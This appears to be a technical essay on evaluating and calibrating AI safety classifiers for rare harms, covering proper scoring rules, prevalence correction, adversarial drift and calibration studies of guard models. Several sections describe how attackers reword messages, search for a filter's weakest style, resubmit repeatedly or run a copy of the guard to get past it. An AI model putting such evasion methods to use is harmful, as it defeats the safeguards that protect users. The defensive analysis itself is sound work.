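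*Who has the best probabilities?* describes an asymmetric scoring rule for rare events such as earthquakes. When the rule is written so that lower is better and a perfect forecast scores zero, a forecast of *x* scores *x* for a harmless message and *x* − 1 − ln *x* for a harmful one. The rule gives threshold *t* a weight of 1/*t*, which increases as *t* approaches 0 but not as it approaches 1. About 43% of the weight above 0.001 falls below 0.02. The rule is strictly proper, has no settings to choose and also gives the broad classifier the better score. Like the logarithmic score, it is infinite if a harmful message had a forecast of zero.

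### Choosing the weights

An operator who knows roughly how serious each kind of error is can build this into the score. In *Weighted Brier Score*, Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) propose using a Beta density, a bell-shaped or skewed curve, as the weight. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes the resulting family of scores, in which the weight is proportional to *t*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *t*)^(*b* − 1). Setting *a* and *b* to 1 gives the Brier score, and letting both approach 0 gives the logarithmic score. Every score in the family with positive *a* and *b* is strictly proper.

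Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on simulated medical data. Two calibrated models had the same Brier score and ranked patients equally well overall. With Beta weights that favored low thresholds, the first scored 0.096 and the second 0.073, because the second was better at decisions made at those thresholds. They then exaggerated the second model's probabilities. Its results at a threshold of 0.30 did not change, so a measure based on that threshold alone would not reveal the damage, but the weighted score rose from 0.073 to 0.076.

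Setting *a* and *b* means choosing where the curve peaks and how wide it is. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) object in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that people who use the models cannot easily choose or justify the width. The width can change which classifier scores better. The curves with *a* = 2, *b* = 50 and with *a* = 3, *b* = 99 both peak at 0.02, but the narrow classifier scores better under the first, 0.00024 against 0.00025, and the broad one scores better under the second, 0.00020 against 0.00023. The first curve is wider and puts more weight on thresholds above 0.036, where the narrow classifier is the better choice.

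Flores and colleagues' alternative asks only for the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, and weights everything between them equally. They were responding to a 2017 critique by Melissa Assel and colleagues, who argued that the Brier score averages over cost ratios that no doctor would accept. The score is easy to compute:

1. Move every forecast outside the range to the nearest end of it. With a range of 0.005 to 0.05, a forecast of 0.40 becomes 0.05.
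2. Compute the average squared error of these adjusted forecasts.
3. Subtract the average squared error that perfect forecasts would have after the same adjustment.
4. Divide by twice the width of the range.

(The published formula divides by the width alone, which doubles every score but does not change the ranking.) The paper also gives a similar version of the logarithmic score.

They applied both versions to predictions of breast cancer. Guidelines differ on the risk at which they recommend preventive treatment, from 1.66% to 3%. One of the four models had been adjusted during training for a threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds, it had the worst Brier score (0.0415, compared with 0.0263 for the others) and the worst logarithmic score. Within the range that doctors use, it had the best Brier-type score (0.000545, compared with 0.000662). The logarithmic score gives extra weight to low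 thresholds, but not enough to rank the best model for this decision first.

Limiting the range of thresholds leaves the score proper but no longer strictly proper. With a range of 0.005 to 0.05, forecasts of 0.10 and 0.90 for the same message get the same score. If the filter also uses a higher threshold, for example to decide when to suspend an account, the score can't be used to check whether those higher probabilities are right.

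Averaging over a range of thresholds does not avoid the difficulty of choosing weights either. With thresholds from 0.005 to 0.05, the broad classifier has the better score, 0.00019 against 0.00023. Raising the upper limit to 0.10 makes the narrow classifier better, 0.00025 against 0.00032. Flores and colleagues recommend plotting the cost of errors at each threshold to see whether the ranking is stable. Here the two curves would cross at a threshold of 0.036. That figure is more useful to an operator than either average, because the operator then only has to decide whether a miss is worse than 26.5 false alarms.

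Zhu and colleagues argue that the weights need only be broadly right. In their prostate cancer data, the models ranked the same under two different densities favoring low thresholds. They suggest finding the weights by showing doctors cases with stated risks and asking whether they would treat each one. An operator could similarly ask moderators whether they would block a message with a 2% chance of being harmful, or one with a 5% chance.

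Multiplying each squared error by a weight that depends on the forecast resembles threshold weighting, but Sharma warns that it does not give a proper score. For example, dividing the binary Brier score by the forecast seems to emphasize low probabilities. If the forecast is *x* and the true probability of harm is *p*, the expected score is *p*/*x* − 2*p* + *x*, which is lowest when *x* is the square root of *p*. A classifier would therefore do best by reporting 10% for a message with a 1% chance of harm.

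There is less evidence that tailored weights help in training. Sharma devised a weighting that protects against the worst case when an operator is unsure which set of thresholds will matter, while keeping a minimum weight on every threshold. In simulations, models trained with it did not consistently make better decisions. Ordinary logarithmic training gave the lowest average cost when the model was flexible enough to fit the truth, but did worst when it was not. In that second case, the Brier score and two tailored scores were nearly equal. The data were artificial and the models very simple, so these results don't show how a large guard would respond.

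### Why counting harmful messages more distorts the probabilities

A simpler remedy for rarity is to multiply the score of every harmful message by some number *w*. Developers often do this in training so that the few harmful examples have more influence. If the true probability of harm is *p*, the expected weighted score is

*w* × *p* × *S*(*x*, harmful) + (1 − *p*) × *S*(*x*, harmless)

Dividing by *wp* + 1 − *p* does not change which report is best, and it turns the two multipliers into probabilities that sum to one. The result is the ordinary expected score for a message whose probability of harm is

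*p*\* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

Every strictly proper rule therefore rewards reporting *p*\* instead of *p*. The weight multiplies the odds of harm by *w*.

With a weight of 50, the best report for a 2% chance of harm is about 50%, and for a 10% chance it is 85%. Blocking at 0.50 then stops the same messages as blocking at 1/51 would with accurate probabilities. In principle, the weight builds the operator's threshold into the probabilities without changing any decision at that threshold. Problems arise when someone reads the 85% as a probability, or when a second filter that weighs errors differently uses the same number. Anyone who knows *w* can convert a report *x* back to the true value with *x* / (*x* + *w*(1 − *x*)).

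Giving the mean squared errors on harmful and harmless messages equal weight, to treat the two groups fairly, also makes each harmful message count more. At a prevalence of 0.1%, each harmful message counts 999 times as much as a harmless one, and a classifier that cannot tell them apart would score best by always assigning a probability of 50%. Zhu and colleagues reject such class weights for evaluation because they do not correspond to the consequences of decisions, which makes them hard to choose or interpret. Class weights change which probability scores best, unlike threshold weights, which change how much each error in the probability counts.

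Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested class weights on a Polish safety classifier with five categories. They trained it twice with the same data and settings, but the second time they gave more weight to harmful examples in rarer categories. On held-out messages similar to the training data, average F1 rose from 0.911 to 0.914. On 520 harmful prompts written in a different style, average F1 fell from 0.699 to 0.656, the ECE worsened from 0.092 to 0.133, and the Brier score worsened from 0.075 to 0.093.

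These results are consistent with the warning about class weights but do not test the formula directly, because Górski and colleagues trained with focal loss, which gives easy examples less weight and is not a proper score even without class weights. All 520 prompts were harmful, about 97% of them related to crime, and only four belonged to the category for vulgar language. Calibration was therefore measured on an unusual set of messages, and the average F1 depends heavily on a few of them.

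### From a balanced test to real traffic

Test sets often contain about as many harmful messages as harmless ones, which avoids having to label hundreds of thousands of messages. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that medical researchers also commonly add cases of a rare class to their training data. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a balanced set has the same effect as a weight of 999 on harmful messages. Using 1/999 in the formula for *p*\* undoes that weight.

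Suppose a classifier calibrated on a balanced set gives a message a 99% probability of harm, or odds of 99 to 1. If one message in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, the operator divides those odds by 999, which gives about 0.099 to 1, or a probability of 9%. A message would need a probability of about 99.999% on the balanced set to have a 99% chance of being harmful in real traffic. More generally, the operator multiplies the odds by the new prevalence odds and divides by the old ones. With several classes, the operator multiplies each probability by the ratio of that class's new prevalence to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) credits this well-known formula to Marco Saerens and colleagues and to Charles Elkan. Adding the logarithm of the prior odds to LLaDA-Guard's output is the same correction.

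*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) stresses that the classifier must be calibrated before the correction, because classifiers are often overconfident. The correction can greatly magnify small errors near certainty. If the classifier assigns 99.9% when the right figure on the balanced set is 99%, it is wrong by less than one percentage point. After the correction, the probability is 50% when it should be 9%. The original error would barely affect an ECE measured on the balanced set.

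To estimate a score for real traffic, the operator corrects the forecasts and weights the test messages. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, each harmful message in a balanced set gets a weight of 0.002 and each harmless one a weight of 1.998. These weights do not distort the result, because the forecasts have been corrected to the same prevalence. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) uses weights similarly to estimate Brier skill for a different mix of clinical contexts.

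A balanced test set can have too few harmless messages to measure false alarms, and weighting the results does not fix this. Suppose the set has 1,000 harmless messages and a filter raises no false alarms on them. With 95% confidence, its false alarm rate is at most about 0.3%. That would still allow nearly 3,000 false alarms in a million real messages, three times the number of harmful messages. A random sample of the same size would have more harmless messages but too few harmful ones to measure misses.

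As with LLaDA-Guard, the correction also assumes that harmful messages in the test resemble harmful messages in use, and that harmless messages in the test resemble harmless ones in use. This is plausible when an operator draws both groups at random from the same traffic and keeps a larger share of the harmful ones. It is doubtful when the harmful test messages are blatant requests or the harmless ones are borderline questions. People who reword requests to get past a filter can also make the assumption false.

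Górski and colleagues found that the assumption can fail badly for harmless messages. With the same thresholds, their classifier wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the safe texts in a validation set, but between 10% and 86% of the negative examples in four public test sets. The highest figure came from a social media collection whose "neutral" posts were often profane. A correction for prevalence uses one false alarm rate for all harmless messages, so it could not have predicted any of these figures from the others.

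Operators may not know the real prevalence either. They can estimate it from the share of messages that a filter flags, if they know how often it flags harmful and harmless ones. But when harmful messages are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful messages and the operator believes it flags 1% of harmless ones. If it actually flags 1.1% of harmless ones and the true prevalence is 0.1%, the operator will estimate a prevalence of 0.23%.

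In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore average over a range of prevalences instead of choosing one. They fix how bad one error is relative to the other, correct the forecasts for each prevalence in the range, and average the benefit of the resulting decisions. The average is uniform in log odds, so about half the weight in a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 falls below 1 in 1,000. Over that range, a 99% forecast from a balanced set corresponds to a corrected probability between 1% and 50%. With a threshold of 2%, the filter should allow the message at the lowest prevalence and block it at the highest.

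A version of the logarithmic score that limits forecasts to a range gives this average without recomputing the decisions at every prevalence. It still assumes that harmful and harmless messages each stay the same in kind as their proportions change. The method's developers also warn that the estimate can vary widely from one sample to another when one kind of error counts more than the other and the prevalence also changes. They suggest repeatedly resampling the test messages to compute a margin of error, which an operator using the score for a rare harm would want to report.

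## What changes when attackers alter the inputs

The prevalence correction assumes that harmful messages in real use resemble those in the test, but people trying to get past a filter have a strong incentive to make theirs look different.

### Three ways the data can change

The mix of categories can change while the messages in each category stay the same, which statisticians call label shift. After a shooting makes the news, for example, a filter might receive more weapons requests of the usual kind. Flores and colleagues describe label shift as a causal chain in which the setting determines how common each class is, and the class determines what the messages look like. If the link between class and messages is the same in every setting, the prevalence correction is enough.

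The kind of message can also change, as when users start writing in another language or pasting in long documents. Each text still has the same label under the policy, so a classifier that assigned the right probability to every possible text would need no correction. Real classifiers learn from a limited range of texts, and their probabilities can be badly wrong outside that range.

A new policy changes how messages should be labeled, as when Ding and colleagues applied strict and loose policies to the same texts. The operator then has to relabel the test messages before any score is meaningful.

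According to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), attackers change only the malicious items, and they tailor the changes to make the classifier in use fail. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives each of 12,000 messages a probability of either 0.05 or 0.90. Attackers then reword 1,000 of the harmful messages that would have received 0.90 so that they receive 0.05.

| Stated probability | Messages before | Harmful before | Messages after | Harmful after | Frequency after |
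|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 500 | 11,000 | 1,500 | 0.136 |
| 0.90 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 800 | 0.800 |

Harmful messages make up 19% of the total both before and after attackers alter the inputs, so a prevalence correction would change nothing. The binary Brier score rises from 0.055 to 0.129. Recalibrating, by replacing each stated probability with the frequency of harmful messages now observed at that probability, would lower the score only to 0.121. Most of the increase comes from the classifier's reduced ability to distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones, which recalibration cannot restore.

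### Why a good test score may not carry over

The Brier score is strictly proper both before and after the attack, but the forecast with the best expected score for the lower group rises from 0.05 to 0.136. A test on the old messages would still give the best expected score to 0.05. As Flores and colleagues say of accuracy, a test result is valid for a classifier in use only if the data in use match the test data.

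A change in the data can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose classifier A has a binary Brier score of 0.02 on ordinary messages and 0.40 on disguised ones, while classifier B has 0.03 and 0.20. If a share *d* of the traffic is disguised, their overall scores are

A: 0.02 × (1 − *d*) + 0.40 × *d* = 0.02 + 0.38*d*

B: 0.03 × (1 − *d*) + 0.20 × *d* = 0.03 + 0.17*d*

The two are equal when 0.21*d* = 0.01, so B is better once disguised messages make up more than about 4.8% of the traffic.

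| Share of disguised messages | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 1% | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| 4.8% | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10% | 0.058 | 0.047 |
| 50% | 0.210 | 0.115 |

Classifier A would score better in a test on last month's traffic, in which 1% of messages were disguised. Collecting more of last month's messages would make the operator more certain of that ranking, but would not show how the classifiers compare when 10% of messages are disguised.

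Whether the reversal matters also depends on the threshold for blocking messages. Suppose every disguised message is harmful and each classifier assigns a single probability to all of them. A's score of 0.40 then corresponds to a probability of 0.37, and B's score of 0.20 to a probability of 0.55. A filter that blocks at 0.50 would miss all the disguised messages with A and catch them all with B, but one that blocks at 0.25 would catch them all with either classifier.

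### When attackers search for errors

This comparison treats the disguised messages as fixed, but attackers choose them. Suppose harmful messages come in ten equally common styles, and a classifier has a Brier score of 0.02 on nine of them and 0.82 on the tenth, for an average of 0.10. If attackers find out which style works and all switch to it, the score on harmful messages rises to 0.82, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The test average was correct for the original mix of styles, but it underestimated the error under attack because it gave the weakest style only a tenth of the weight.

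Attackers who can keep trying don't need to know where a filter is weak. If a filter misses 1% of harmful messages and each attempt succeeds independently at that rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one message through. The 1% miss rate is correct for a single attempt, but the operator may care more about whether a determined person eventually succeeds.

Attackers' search for errors also makes it hard to compare classifiers fairly. If classifier A has been in use for a year, most of the disguised messages in the operator's records are ones that got past A. Testing both classifiers on them puts A at a disadvantage, because nobody has yet searched for B's errors. Soon after the operator installs B, its score might rise from 0.20 to well above A's 0.40. A fairer test gives attackers the same time and access to each classifier and scores each one on the messages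 written against it.

### Scoring each source separately

An operator can avoid guessing the share of attacks by scoring each source of messages separately and reporting the worst score. The worst scores are 0.40 for A and 0.20 for B, so B ranks better by this measure regardless of the share of attacks. This suits an operator who expects attackers to concentrate where a classifier is weakest.

The worst score may come from the source that is hardest to judge, not the one the classifier handles worst. Also reporting each source's skill score helps distinguish a weak classifier from a hard source. If a classifier is equally good on ten sources and each score has a standard error of 0.02, chance alone will make the worst of the ten about 0.03 too high on average.

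A source should also include harmless messages that resemble the attacks. Otherwise, a classifier can get a perfect score on that source by always reporting a probability of 1.

The worst score is a better guide for choosing a classifier than for adjusting its probabilities. Suppose a classifier cannot distinguish a group of ordinary messages, of which 10% are harmful, from a group of disguised ones, of which 60% are harmful. It has to give both groups the same forecast *x*, and the expected Brier scores are

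ordinary: (*x* − 0.10)² + 0.09

disguised: (*x* − 0.60)² + 0.24

The worse of these two scores is lowest when *x* is 0.50, where both equal 0.25. But if only 5% of such messages are disguised, the true probability of harm is 0.125. A developer who tuned the classifier to minimize its worst score would get a forecast of 0.50, four times the true probability.

### The minimax forecast

The forecast of 0.50 is a minimax forecast, which means it makes the worst expected score over a set of possible distributions as low as possible. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) treats the choice of forecast as a game. The forecaster picks a forecast, an opponent picks a distribution from the set, and the forecaster's loss is the expected score. Under fairly broad conditions, the minimax forecast is the distribution in the set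 with the highest entropy, which is the least predictable one.

The opponent can mix the two groups above in any proportion, so the probability of harm can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.60. Within that range, the binary Brier score's entropy, *x*(1 − *x*), is highest at 0.50.

The reason is easiest to see with the tangent construction for proper rules:

1. Against the distribution with the highest entropy, every forecast has an expected score at least equal to that entropy. No forecast can therefore guarantee anything lower.
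2. If the forecast is that same distribution, its expected score against any other allowed distribution is the height there of the tangent to the entropy curve.
3. If the tangent were higher at some other allowed distribution, the curve would rise in that direction, and the forecast would not be at the highest allowed point.

The third step requires a smooth curve and an allowed set that includes every mixture of its members.

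If the opponent can choose any distribution, the minimax forecast gives every class the same probability. With two classes, that means a 50% probability of harm for every message. With "safe" and five harm categories, each class gets one sixth, so the probability of harm is 83%. Splitting violence into two categories would raise it to 86%, even though the messages are the same. A filter with a threshold of 0.25 would block every message in all three cases, so an unrestricted worst case is no use for screening.

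The minimax forecast is more useful when the opponent's choices are limited. If the operator is confident that the probability of harm for a group of messages lies between 0.1% and 5%, the minimax forecast is 5%, the end of the range nearer to one half. The padded score for top-*k* lists uses the same idea. If the listed probabilities are correct and an opponent can divide the remaining probability among the unlisted classes in any way, the minimax forecast spreads it equally among them. The expected score of this forecast is the same however the opponent divides the probability. Grünwald and Dawid call a forecast with this property an "equalizer rule".

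These limits are hard to justify, because an operator who could say how far attackers might raise the probability of harm in each group would already know most of what the test was meant to find out. Grünwald and Dawid stay neutral on whether anyone should use minimax forecasts, and warn that all minimax approaches have problems. One is that the forecast, by design, overstates or understates the probability in every case except the worst one. Another is that the distribution with the worst expected score may just be the least predictable one.

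Another version of the problem penalizes the forecaster only for the excess over the best achievable score. For the two groups of messages, this changes the minimax forecast from 0.50 to 0.35, halfway between 0.10 and 0.60. This version better suits an operator who mainly wants to avoid stating the wrong probability.

### Guarantees without a fixed distribution

Another approach does not assume that messages come from a fixed distribution. A forecaster and an adversary play many rounds. In each round, the forecaster states a probability, the adversary chooses the outcome, and both then see what the other did. The forecaster tries to make the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies over all the rounds.

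*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster needs randomness to stay calibrated against an adversary. An adversary that can predict each forecast can choose "harmless" whenever the forecast is at least 0.50 and "harmful" whenever it is lower, making every forecast wrong by at least 0.50. But a forecaster who draws each probability partly at random can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the adversary does. The adversary may know the method and all past forecasts, but not the current draw.

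How quickly this happens is still an open question. Researchers measure the total calibration error, which is the ECE with one bin for each stated probability, multiplied by the number of rounds. The classical method keeps this total to the order of *T*^(2/3) after *T* rounds. Ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 for a million messages, or an average gap of 0.01. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) lowers the exponent to about 0.6629, and the total to about 9,500. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) proves that no forecaster can do better than an exponent of 0.54389, or about 1,800 for a million messages, even if the adversary has to fix all the outcomes in advance.

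Part of the difficulty is that the usual calibration error treats 0.300 and 0.301 as unrelated forecasts. For a smoother measure that tiny changes in the forecasts barely affect, *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) shows that the best possible rate for the total error is the square root of *T*, the number of forecasts. That is about 1,000 for a million messages, or an average of 0.001 per message, which is as large as the prevalence if one message in a thousand is harmful.

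In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart argue that calibration against any adversary is no evidence of expertise, because anyone can achieve it, and that a forecaster's Brier score is the better test.

### Protecting users with different thresholds

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure closer to what an operator needs. A forecaster's regret is the difference between its total score and that of a forecast that always states the overall share of harmful messages, which is known only in hindsight. The U-calibration error is the largest regret under any proper scoring rule with values between −1 and 1. If this error is small, no user loses much by acting on the forecasts instead of the overall share, whatever their threshold.

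A good Brier score does not give this protection. In one of their examples, restated here for a filter, half of the messages are harmful and the classifier always reports 0 or 1. It is right 80% of the time for harmful and harmless messages alike. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always reporting 0.50. Now take an operator who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm and so blocks at 0.10. With a penalty of 0.9 for each miss and 0.1 for each false alarm, the average penalties are

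classifier: 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.10

always reporting 0.50: 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05

Always reporting 0.50 blocks everything, which is better for this operator than trusting the classifier. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper rule has the same weakness: a forecaster can score as well under that rule as one who always reports the overall share, and still do much worse for some user. Each bounded rule is a mixture of single-threshold scores, which makes it easier to check them all. The largest regret over single thresholds is at least half the U-calibration error.

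Calibration is enough to keep regret low, but it is not necessary. Suppose the first half of a series of messages is all harmful, the second half is all harmless, and a forecaster reports the share of harmful messages so far. The forecasts stay at 1 during the first half and then fall gradually to 0.50. They are badly calibrated, since every message with a forecast below 1 is harmless. Over a long series, the forecaster still scores as well as one that always forecasts the overall share of 0.50, under every bounded proper rule.

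This makes a low U-calibration error easier to achieve than calibration. For yes-or-no questions, Kleinberg and colleagues give a method that draws each forecast at random from values near the share of messages that have been harmful so far. Its regret grows only with the square root of *T*. In *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration*, Dewasurendra (2026) extends this to several classes with a similar method. It draws each forecast from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities that sum to one. For *K* classes, its expected regret is at most 4√(*KT*) under any one bounded proper rule.

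With six classes and a million messages, that limit is about 9,800. The limit is much lower for smooth rules, at about 74 under the Brier score. The general limit is too loose for rare harms. If 1,000 of the million messages are harmful, missing all of them would add only about 1,960 to the total on the same scale for an operator with a threshold of 0.02, so the theorem does not rule out a forecaster that misses all the harm.

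Neither method reads the messages. Both use only the counts of past outcomes, so they cannot tell a request for a bomb recipe from a question about chemistry homework. In *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, Kuleshov and Ermon (2016) show how to combine a sequential guarantee with a classifier that does read them:

1. The classifier gives each message a probability.
2. The method sorts the message into a bucket with others that received similar probabilities.
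3. A separate calibration routine for that bucket states a new probability, based on past outcomes in the bucket.
4. The routine sees the true label and updates itself.

The new probabilities are calibrated in the long run and nearly as accurate as the originals, even if an adversary chooses the messages. However, learning is slower because each routine receives only part of the traffic. With 100 equally used buckets, the limit on the average error is ten times as high.

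Kuleshov and Ermon prove that calibrating forecasts without losing accuracy works only if accuracy is measured with a proper score. Absolute error is not proper because it rewards exaggerated forecasts, so calibrating forecasts can make them score worse.

### Why attackers call for full calibration

For outcomes such as the weather, Kleinberg and colleagues see no obvious benefit in calibration beyond a low U-calibration error. They suggest that calibration may be worth insisting on when the outcome depends on someone who cares what the user of the forecasts will do, as an attacker facing a filter does. An opponent can manipulate a user who only does as well as the best single action. In the series that changes from harmful to harmless, a filter with a threshold of 0.25 would block every message. A filter that used the overall share of harmful messages, 0.50, would do the same, so the regret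 is zero. But the operator could have avoided all the false alarms by allowing messages whenever the forecast fell below 1.

*Proper Calibeating* (2026) uses this stricter comparison, which lets a user choose, in hindsight, a different action for each stated probability. It proves that a forecasting method is calibrated if and only if every user with bounded gains and losses has no regret of this kind. An operator facing attackers therefore has a good reason to accept the slower rates for calibration.

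Calibrating each harm category separately would not give this protection. In a three-class example by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user who acted on forecasts calibrated in this weaker sense gained an average of 4.33 per round, while acting on the overall share of each class gained 4.67.

All these guarantees also require the current random draw to stay hidden. Dewasurendra notes that no guarantee is possible if the adversary sees the forecast before choosing the outcome. An attacker who can run a copy of a guard model knows its forecast for any message in advance, so the operator would have to add the randomness after the message arrives. Randomness can also help someone who resubmits the same message. If each new draw gives the message a 10% chance of passing, it has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The operator could prevent this by reusing the first draw for repeated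 messages, although slightly altered copies would be harder to recognize.

### The labels that filters lack

The sequential methods receive the true label after every forecast, just as a weather forecaster finds out each day whether it rained. An operator rarely finds out whether an allowed message was harmful, because reviewers mostly see messages that the filter flagged, and nobody labels the rest.

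Researchers call a similar problem apple tasting. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes someone who judges apples by their appearance and learns whether one is bad only by tasting it, after which it can't be sold. The paper gives spam filtering as a practical case. *Apple Tasting* (2023) sets out a formal version in which the learner sees the true label only after predicting 1. The learner in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) can choose the order of the items but also gets no feedback after predicting 0.

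Without labels for the messages a filter allows, an operator can correct the probabilities that cause false alarms but not the ones that let harmful messages through. Suppose a classifier gives too many harmless messages a probability of 0.60, and the filter flags them. Reviewers mark them as harmless, and a calibration routine lowers the probability. Then attackers find a wording that receives 0.02, and 30% of the messages at that level become harmful. The filter allows them, reviewers never label them, and the probability stays at 0.02. The operator's records could show excellent calibration on the labeled messages while the attack continues.

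Learning is still possible with one-sided feedback, where the learner sees labels only for the items it predicts as 1. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of rules learnable with full feedback in the easiest standard setting is also learnable with one-sided feedback. But this result concerns yes-or-no predictions and does not show that the learner's probabilities would be calibrated.

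A practical remedy is to check some of the allowed messages at random. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an algorithm that David Helmbold and colleagues published in 2000, which occasionally checks an item it would otherwise have skipped. A filter can do the same with the weighted random sampling already suggested for rare harms. The sequential guarantees then still apply on average, provided attackers can't predict which messages the operator will check.

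The guarantees weaken, though. If reviewers label one message in a thousand, a million messages provide 1,000 labels. The limit on average regret then rises from about 0.001 to about 0.03 for a method whose average regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, again ignoring constant factors. Random checks are also slow to reveal a new attack. If reviewers check one in a thousand allowed messages, about 1,000 attack messages get through on average before a reviewer sees one. An attack that accounts for 100 of a million messages a day would take about ten days to reach that number.

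Operators would find some attacks sooner by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. But Liu and colleagues found that guard models remain poorly calibrated on disguised prompts, which is a reason not to rely on that alone. An attacker may have found a way to write harmful messages that the classifier scores as very unlikely to be harmful, so the operator also needs to keep checking a random share of the messages with the lowest probabilities.

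## What tests of real classifiers show, and what they allow a filter to decide

Five studies published between 2024 and 2026 measured the probabilities that real safety classifiers assign. All five use only two labels, such as safe and unsafe, and most of their test sets contain a much larger share of harmful messages than ordinary traffic does. Their results show how far operators can trust these probabilities, and how to set a threshold when they can't.

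### How far off the probabilities are

In the oldest of the five, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets in 2024. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer guards have replaced most of the nine. All nine could classify replies, and six could also classify prompts. Average ECE ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% on prompts, and from 11.4% (MD-Judge) to 28.0% on replies. ECE also varied widely between datasets. Llama-Guard's was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

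One of the datasets contains jailbreak prompts. WildGuard labeled these well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. The other five guards had ECEs between 40.4% and 69.3%.

Overconfidence can't explain most of WildGuard's error. If every prompt in the set was harmful, as one would expect of a collection of attacks, an F1 of 92.8% means WildGuard caught about 87% of them. Confident misses can then add at most 13 percentage points to the ECE. The rest, at least 21 points, must come from prompts that WildGuard flagged correctly but with too little confidence.

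A test with only harmful prompts makes any guard look too unsure. Suppose a calibrated guard gives a group of prompts a probability of 0.80, and 80% of them are harmful. If the test keeps only the harmful ones, the guard's probability appears 0.20 too low. Part of WildGuard's 34.9% therefore comes from the choice of test set, and the figure does not show that WildGuard lets most attacks through.

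Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard, their guard that measures how well each label predicts the text, with 12 other guards in 2026. They averaged the results over seven datasets that they had not used to train it. These are the figures for six of the guards:

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.0875 | 0.0845 | 0.326 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0951 | 0.0984 | 0.474 |
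| WildGuard | 0.1091 | 0.1037 | 0.479 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 0.1181 | 0.1081 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.1384 | 0.1129 | 0.483 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.1274 | 0.1265 | 1.687 |

LLaDA-Guard has the best result in every column. Its labels are only slightly better than WildGuard's, with an average F1 of 84.9% against 84.8%, so its advantage over WildGuard is mostly in its probabilities.

The two proper scores rank different guards second among the 13 tested. Llama Guard 3 is second on the Brier score and fourth on the logarithmic score, while Granite Guardian 3.2 is fifth on the Brier score and second on the logarithmic score. Llama Guard 4's Brier score is 1.5 times LLaDA-Guard's, but its logarithmic score is more than five times as high, so it must have given the correct label a probability extremely close to zero on some messages. An operator who acts on small probabilities of harm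 should avoid using Llama Guard 4's probabilities without correcting them.

Na reports an ECE of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, the fast guard that screens replies without writing out its reasoning. That is about half of LLaDA-Guard's ECE, but the comparison is weak because ECEs from different studies can differ widely even for the same guard and dataset. On ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 19.8% for WildGuard and 14.5% for Llama Guard 3, while Lek and colleagues measured 8.0% and 7.7%. The gap must come from details such as the prompt template, the exact messages or the binning.

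### Whether a correction carries over to other messages

Temperature scaling needs labeled messages, and an operator may not have any from the right source. Liu and colleagues therefore fitted each guard's temperature on one small dataset, the 450 prompts of XSTest, and used it on all the other datasets. On replies, this lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine guards, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The average ECE of the ninth, MD-Judge, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. On prompts, only one of the six guards improved by more than a percentage point.

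They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. The operator runs the guard on a blank message, divides each label's probability by the one it received there, and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, Llama-Guard gives a blank message a 75.5% probability of being safe. If it gives a real message 60%, the corrected figure is

(0.60 / 0.755) / (0.60 / 0.755 + 0.40 / 0.245) = 0.33

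This method gave the lowest average ECE on prompts for four of the six guards, but it raised WildGuard's average from 14.4% to 24.1%.

Contextual calibration treats any preference for "safe" on a blank message as a bias, even though a blank message is safe. WildGuard gives a blank message a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies WildGuard's odds of harm by 199 for every message. As expected, WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% or less on the two datasets with only harmful prompts, and rose from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where most prompts are harmless. Contextual calibration also reduced the ECE of five of the six guards on the jailbreak prompts. This is weak evidence for the method, because any correction that raises the probability of harm looks good on a set of attacks.

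A few labeled examples from the same source as the test data improve calibration more than many from a different source. When Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data, Llama-Guard3's ECE on that dataset's test prompts fell from 20.5% to 16.4%. The temperature from XSTest lowered it only to 20.4%. On replies, the XSTest temperature raised the ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the WildGuardMix temperature lowered it to 8.6%.

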